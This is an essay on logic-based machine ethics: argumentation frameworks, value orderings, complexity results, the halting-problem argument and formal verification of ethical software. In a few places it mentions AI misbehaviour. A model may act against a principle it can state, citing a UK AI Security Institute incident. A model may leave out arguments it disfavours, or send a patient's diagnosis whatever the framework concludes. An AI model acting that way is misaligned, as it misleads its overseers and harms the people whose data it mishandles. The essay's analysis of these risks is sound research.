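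The model also determines which arguments attack which. If it makes GPT-4o's mistake about obligation and permission, it may treat "the assistant must tell her" and "the assistant may tell her" as conflicting and add an attack between arguments that agree. Software can catch some errors of this kind. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used a logic solver to check that each duty in a dilemma could be fulfilled alone but not both together, which eliminated 29 of their 185 candidates. The solver checked only a model's translation of the story into logic, and that translation could not express that one duty outweighs the other, which a value-based framework can do.

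Some hybrids give arguments numerical strengths instead of accepting or rejecting them outright, as in Yin and colleagues' medical example. Suppose an argument's final strength is its initial weight multiplied by one minus the strength of its attacker, and that if A's final strength is above 0.5, the assistant tells the daughter.

| Initial weights from the model | Final strength of B | Final strength of A | Verdict |
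|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.9, B 0.8, C 0.6 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.32) ≈ 0.61 | tell her |
| A 0.9, B 0.8, C 0.4 | 0.8 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.48 | 0.9 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.47 | do not tell her |

Both calculations are correct, but the verdict depends on whether the model gives the form a weight of 0.6 or 0.4. If it cannot give a good reason for choosing one weight over the other, the designer should treat the case as undecided and pass it to a member of staff.

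The hybrid's verdicts pass the test of production, but a model already inclined to tell the daughter could leave out B. A designer can reduce this risk by prompting a second model to argue for the father's privacy, although two models with similar training may overlook the same things.

Whether the system acts on the framework's verdict depends on how it is designed. If the language model can send messages on its own, it can tell the daughter the diagnosis whatever the framework concludes. The designer therefore has to make the messaging system send a diagnosis only when the extension contains an argument for sending it.

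## What logic-based machine ethics cannot supply

Formal argumentation ensures that a verdict follows from the arguments, attacks and values that people have supplied, but it does not show that these are right or complete. For example, a messaging system that follows its framework will send a diagnosis to the wrong person if the framework is wrong about who may see it.

### Who decides what matters most

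Which arguments are accepted depends on their premises, the attacks between them and, in a value-based framework, the order of values. The semantics takes all of these as given, so it can justify a selfish Hal in taking Carla's insulin, keeping his money and letting her die. Someone who rejects Hal's order of values has no reason to agree with him just because his argument is accepted.

Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that the order must come from elsewhere, and look for it in the society where the machine will act. One of their sources is case law, on the assumption that the moral order is at least compatible with the one courts apply. The program AGATHA builds a theory to explain a set of cases, then improves it until it finds no theory that explains more of them. Another method starts with the arguments a court accepted and uses a dialogue game to find the audiences that would accept them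 all.

A single decision may reveal very little about how to rank values. In Bench-Capon's version of the insulin case, Hal may take the insulin whether life ranks above or below property, so a ruling that he may take it does not help to choose between the two orders. Only a ruling on whether he must compensate Carla would do that. The law also does not cover much of everyday morality. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that lying is legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged if a machine constantly deceived them. Courts also change their views. In a 1972 death penalty case, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall noted that precedent sometimes has to "bow to changing values".

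Bench-Capon and Modgil's other source is stories with a moral, which make the values and the recommended choice clear. But the morals of different stories can conflict. Aesop's ant refuses to feed a grasshopper who sang all summer, while the father in the parable of the Prodigal Son holds a feast for a son who wasted his inheritance. Choosing which stories to use therefore means choosing the values. A story may also stop giving guidance when its circumstances change. In Bench-Capon and Modgil's version of the fable, the ant has promised the grasshopper food in return for her singing, and he must feed her if he has food to spare. If the harvest fails and he would starve if he fed her, they think he could justify either keeping his promise or saving his own life.

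A designer could instead ask the people affected. *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, compares four researchers' views on how to build ethical machines. Vivek Nallur suggests that when principles conflict, the machine should follow the one its stakeholders prefer for that kind of case. His example is a telepresence robot, through which a carer can see and talk to an elderly patient. The carer may need to check on the patient while the patient is in the bedroom and expects privacy. The stakeholders' preferences have some authority because they have to live with the result. But the dilemma exists because the carer and the patient want different things. Tolmeijer and colleagues mention three problems for any such method: whose values to include, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them.

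The best defence of formal frameworks is that every way of making moral decisions, including a hospital ethics committee's, starts from unproved premises. With a formal framework, a critic can at least see which premise or ranking to dispute. That is a good reason to use one to record and examine moral reasoning, but it doesn't give the framework's verdicts any authority of their own.

Several orders may also fit the same court decisions or stories. Bench-Capon and Modgil warn that giving every machine the same order would impose the designer's view of morality, and suggest that some diversity may be welcome. Diversity is probably welcome among care robots in different homes, but it would be less so among cars meeting on a narrow road, where each driver needs to predict what the other car will do.

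### Arguments that nobody has entered

The grounded extension contains every argument that nothing attacks, and the framework includes only the objections someone has put into it. An argument can therefore be accepted because nobody thought of the counterargument.

A defender can reply that this makes the method usable. Nobody can list every exception in advance, so a system needs to act on the arguments it has and change its verdict when a new one arrives, which an argumentation framework allows. This works well for a bank, which can reconsider a loan. It works less well for a self-driving car that lacks an argument about a pedestrian, because the car may hit the pedestrian before the verdict can be changed.

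People may also think of an argument and keep it to themselves. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a man accused of murder after investigators find his ID card near the scene. He says someone had stolen the card, and later adds that he was at a certain facility at the time. The prosecutor replies that nobody can enter that facility without an ID card, so the man must still have had his. The prosecutor could not use this argument until the man mentioned the facility, so the man would have done better to leave it out. An avatar negotiating on behalf of a manufacturer would have the same incentive to withhold arguments.

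Designers can invite outsiders to look for objections and require stakeholders to disclose what they know. This makes gaps less likely, but no calculation inside the framework can show that the set of arguments is complete, because a missing objection may rest on a consideration that nobody involved has thought of.

### What counts as harm

Rules apply to cases through general terms, such as "harm" or "vehicle", and a rule does not determine everything its terms cover. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this *open texture*. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly applies to a lorry, but less clearly to a child's bicycle. A designer can add a definition of "vehicle", but the definition will contain further general terms. Eventually a person or a system has to judge whether a term fits the case.

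Louise Dennis, who co-wrote the paper on automating machine ethics, shows how a logic-based system can go wrong even if its reasoning is correct. Under the doctrine of double effect, an agent may not perform an action if any of its intended consequences is harmful. Suppose a smart home has to turn on the lights so that people can evacuate at night. If the designers have classified using up resources as harmful, and the system treats the lights' use of electricity as intended, the doctrine forbids turning them on. To permit it, the designers must classify the electricity use as either harmless or unintended. Dennis also doubts that anyone has a philosophically satisfactory account of what it means for a machine to intend an outcome.

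People can argue about classifications as well as actions. A defeasible rule could classify using up resources as harmful, and an undercutting argument could show that the rule does not apply when the resources protect people. Lawyers argue about classifications all the time, and constitutive norms can record the results. This often reduces the need for judgement by replacing a difficult question with easier ones, such as whether there is a fire, but some judgement is still needed.

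Particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, make the more radical objection that a reason for an act in one case may be a reason against it in another. If a joke would amuse people, that is usually a reason to tell it. But if they would be laughing at somebody's humiliation, their amusement may make telling it worse. An order of values can't represent this change. Suppose a framework contains the argument that one should tell the joke because it promotes amusement. Ranking amusement lower makes this argument easier to defeat, but doesn't turn it into an argument against telling the joke.

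A designer can represent the reversal by adding two rules. When the joke humiliates someone, the first rule undercuts the inference from amusement to telling the joke, and the second concludes from the same facts that the joke should not be told. The particularist can answer that the designer already knew about this reversal, and that no finite list of rules covers every reversal. Tolmeijer and colleagues examined 48 ethical machines and classified only two as purely particularist. They explain that such a machine would need either training on every possible case or a way to extrapolate without generalizing. Systems that reason from precedents come closest to meeting this requirement.

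This problem is more serious for some tasks than for others. The designers of a medication robot can add reversals as they discover them, because the same few considerations arise every day. A general assistant may face almost any combination of considerations, so the particularist has a much stronger case there.

### Guidance that relies on judgement

Developers of language models can leave many such questions to the model. OpenAI, for example, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. A developer could write in such a document that a model should ordinarily follow its user's instructions.

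The word "ordinarily" makes this a defeasible rule whose exceptions nobody has listed. Suppose a householder has told her home assistant to keep the lights off at night to save electricity, and a fire breaks out. A language model can work out that she would want the lights on without being given a definition of harm. A logic-based system needs a rule about fires, or a more general rule that covers them.

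The logic-based system is easier to predict than a language model. An engineer can enter the facts about the fire, get the same answer every time and find the rule responsible for it. With a language model, she can only try many versions of the case and hope they are representative. A model may also act against a principle it can state, as in the incident at the UK AI Security Institute. Written guidance does not solve the problem of authority either, since the developer decides what it says.

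The two approaches can handle different tasks. A hospital can write "send a record only to people on its access list" as a formal rule and enforce it with ordinary software, and use a model to decide how to break bad news. Software can enforce only rules whose terms a computer can check, so the hospital could not enforce "do not harm the patient" in the same way.

### How long the calculation takes

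A machine that acts among people has limited time, and some questions about argumentation frameworks are computationally hard. The table gives their worst-case complexity.

| Question about an argument | Finite framework | Infinite framework in which each argument has finitely many attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grounded extension contain it? | polynomial time | Σ⁰₁-complete |
| Does at least one preferred extension contain it? | NP-complete | Π⁰₁-complete |
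| Does every preferred extension contain it? | Π₂ᵖ-complete | in Π¹₁ |

*Making Use of Advances in Answer-Set Programming for Abstract Argumentation Systems* (Dvořák, Gaggl and colleagues, 2011) summarises the results for preferred semantics on finite frameworks. Grounded semantics is easy to compute because each round either adds an argument or ends the calculation, so a framework with 50 arguments needs at most 51 rounds. For preferred semantics, a program has to find an admissible set that contains the argument. It can check a given set quickly, but 50 arguments have about a quadrillion subsets, and no known method avoids exponential time in every case. Checking whether every preferred extension contains the argument is harder still. Even confirming that one set is a preferred extension is coNP-complete, because it requires ruling out every larger admissible set.

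*Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (Xu and Luo, 2026) covers infinite frameworks in which each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them. If an argument is in the grounded extension, a program can eventually confirm this, but if it is not, the program may run forever. For membership of at least one preferred extension, a program can eventually confirm a "no" but not a "yes". *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) proves that even grounded semantics becomes maximally complex if arguments can have infinitely many attackers.

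None of this matters for the insulin case, whose 13 arguments have only 8,192 subsets. A strict order of values also helps, because once it has broken every cycle of attacks, the quick calculation for grounded semantics finds the only preferred extension. Large frameworks with many unresolved cycles are difficult, and they could arise if language models supplied thousands of arguments. Infinite frameworks can arise when an agent reasons about an endless future, but a designer can usually limit how far ahead it looks.

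Better software can also reduce running time without changing the worst case. Dvořák and colleagues found that simpler programs using a new optimization tool ran faster than handcrafted ones on the hardest semantics they tested. Bringsjord and Giancola describe a robot that saves time by reasoning in layers. It first runs a fast, shallow check to see whether a situation needs ethical deliberation. If so, it looks for a similar past decision, and it starts its slow theorem prover only if that fails.

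Choosing what to say in a debate can be harder than judging the debate. In Governatori and colleagues' model, both parties know the facts, but each has some private rules. Deciding which rules to reveal is NP-complete, even though working out what follows from the revealed rules takes only polynomial time. In one example, the facts are *a*, *d* and *f*, and the proponent wants to prove *b*. The parties have these rules:

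- *Proponent:* a ⇒ b, d ⇒ c, c ⇒ b
- *Opponent:* c ⇒ e, (e and f) ⇒ ¬b

If the proponent reveals only *a* ⇒ *b*, she wins. If she also reveals *d* ⇒ *c*, the opponent can use *c* to derive *e* and then ¬*b*, and the conflict leaves *b* unproved. In another example, the proponent fails if she reveals only *a* ⇒ *b* but wins if she reveals everything, so neither strategy is always best.

This difficulty can protect a debate from cheating. *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation* (2020) examines players who collude or spy on each other. Under grounded and stable semantics, exploiting collusion requires more computation than honest play if the game holds players to a stricter standard of behaviour and a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true. But this protection also concerns the worst case, and two avatars with ten arguments each could try every combination.

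### A choice that no algorithm always gets right

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that some moral choices are impossible for computers in principle. In their example, a villain who says she has reformed has written software to control a railway switch. She hands over the code, and a robot must decide whether to release her so that she can install it. The robot should release her if the software never directs a trolley onto a track where people are working, and detain her otherwise. Exactly one choice is right, the robot has all the information, and nothing depends on chance. Yet no algorithm makes the right choice for every program she could have written. The proof has four steps:

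1. No algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If one could, somebody could write a program that applies this algorithm to its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.
2. Take any program B and input *y*. Write switch software that responds to a signal of length *n* by running B on *y* for *n* steps. If B stops within those steps, the software directs the trolley towards the workers. Otherwise it ends harmlessly.
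3. This software always finishes quickly, but some signal makes it dangerous exactly when B eventually stops on *y*.
4. A robot that could recognize all dangerous software could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible.

The proof is correct, but it has limited consequences for machine ethics. It shows only that every algorithm fails on some programs, and Englert and colleagues acknowledge that such programs might be rare. It also depends on signals of unlimited length, but a designer can make a real switch reject long signals. The result applies equally to theorem provers and to neural networks running on ordinary computers, so it is no reason to prefer one to the other.

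The example also defines moral behaviour as making the choice that is in fact right. A human guard who examines the code carefully and finds nothing wrong may be justified in releasing the villain, even if the code later kills someone. Acceptance in an argumentation framework likewise concerns whether a choice is justified, which does not require solving every instance of the halting problem. The example also allows the robot only two options, but a real robot could release the villain and refuse to install her software.

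To limit the problem, Englert and colleagues recommend a law requiring producers of intelligent machines to provide a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. Checking such a proof is routine, even though finding one may be impossible. A robot that accepted only proven software would reject some harmless programs, but it would never install one that violated the specification. Englert and colleagues also fear that governments will excuse their weapons' crimes as provably unavoidable errors, but a government that had deployed a weapon without the required proof could not reasonably do so.

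### What a proof of ethical behaviour proves

A proof that software is ethical shows that the software conforms to a specification, so the proof is only as good as the specification. *Argumentation-Based Logic for Ethical Decision Making* (Almpani, Stefaneas and Frangos, 2022) proposes MAPEC, a calculus meant to guarantee that agents do only what they can prove "ethically acceptable in a human-selected logic". An argument in MAPEC defends an ethical principle with data and a warrant that connects the data to the principle. A policy is a finite set of ethical rules with a complete order of priority. To compare two plans, the agent ignores what they have in common and prefers the plan that defends the more important principle. If the principles are equally important, the agent compares how many each plan defends. An agent's decision is ethical if every other available plan ranks lower.

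A proof that an agent meets this definition would be useful because it would rule out errors in applying the policy. But people choose the rules, their order and the logic, and an agent with a cruel policy could meet the same definition.

The definition also shows how easily a specification can go wrong. If two plans tie for first place, neither ranks below the other, so choosing either one counts as unethical. Another condition ranks a plan with an empty set of arguments above any plan with a non-empty set. As printed, the set contains the arguments that support ethical principles, so an agent could satisfy the definition by choosing a plan that supports no principle. The condition would make sense if the set listed violations instead. A theorem prover would not catch this mistake, because it checks the agent against the printed definition. Almpani and colleagues leave the algorithms for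 future research, so the definition can still be corrected before they are developed.

Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu nevertheless defend formal proof as the only adequate response to what they call the PAID problem, that any powerful, autonomous and intelligent agent is dangerous. They propose four steps: choose an ethical theory and a code of conduct under it, automate reasoning with them, build this reasoning into the machine's operating system, and install the result in the machine. In their example, a company chooses the doctrine of double effect for the robots in a freight yard. When a runaway train is about to destroy five robots, another robot diverts it so that it destroys only one. Anyone can check each step of the reasoning that led to the diversion.

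The argument that statistical learning alone cannot automate ethics has two premises. The first is that ethical theories and principles consist of statements. The second is that applying one requires facts about the particular case, such as whether a killing was premeditated, which data about the past do not contain. These premises support the view that someone who calls a system unfair needs to say what fairness is, but they don't show that a machine must reason by formal proof to behave well. A language model can read a written principle and the facts of a new case, and human drivers obey traffic law without proving theorems about it.

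The third step is a stronger argument for logic. If the ethical rules are only a safeguard on top of the operating system, a criminal or a faulty program may get around them. Building the rules into the system offers a guarantee for everything running on it, which good behaviour in tests cannot provide.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also acknowledge a problem with the first step. After formalizing the main ethical theories, they find that the theories are "pairwise inconsistent" and have no solution ready. Dennis adds that even a system that is ethical by construction needs checks on how its designers described the world, as the smart home example shows. Still, all four authors agree that most current applications that make decisions with ethical impact should use formal ethical reasoning, together with testing, consultation with stakeholders and monitoring after deployment.

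A major objection to this advice is the amount of work it requires. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts 20 person-years. Language models could reduce this work by writing proofs, because a proof checker can reject any mistakes in them. A proof can also be limited to inputs up to a set size, which avoids the endless cases that Englert and colleagues' proof depends on.

A hospital might then be able to afford a proof that its messaging system never sends a diagnosis unless the framework approves. That would remove one source of error but would not make it much easier to decide when the framework should approve. Almost everyone agrees that a program should not crash, so the specification for a proof that it doesn't is fairly uncontroversial. A language model can draft a definition of harm in seconds, but people still have to examine what it covers and decide whether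 they accept it.

### What evaluations have found

If the specification may be wrong, testing the machine's behaviour is essential. Over half of the 48 machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proofs, and only one machine had both. The survey lists Verheij's work on ethical systems design and Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier's model of judgement among those evaluated only with example scenarios. GenEth's developers did better by comparing its results with experts' judgements.

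The field lacks tests partly because people disagree about the correct answers. Public opinion can be badly wrong, as it was when many societies accepted slavery. Experts in ethics disagree on fundamental questions, and the law leaves too much open. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no benchmarks for the field, but they think it is easy to exaggerate the practical importance of these disagreements, because people largely agree about ordinary situations. Tests of a medication robot could start with cases on which nurses, doctors and patients agree, and add dilemmas such as the trolley problem later.

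Researchers have since tested parts of the problem. Alcaraz measured how often a simulated taxi broke norms, and others have compared language models' moral analyses with philosophers' lists. In *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for structured defeasible reasoning, a reasoning engine verifies the answers. A benchmark like this can test whether a system draws the right conclusions from the rules it receives, but not whether the rules are right or complete.

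Developers could test completeness more directly by giving a framework and a hundred realistic cases to people who did not help build it. These people would add any objections they could find, and the developers would recompute the verdicts. If twenty verdicts changed for good reasons, the framework would not be ready for use, even if every calculation and proof had been correct.
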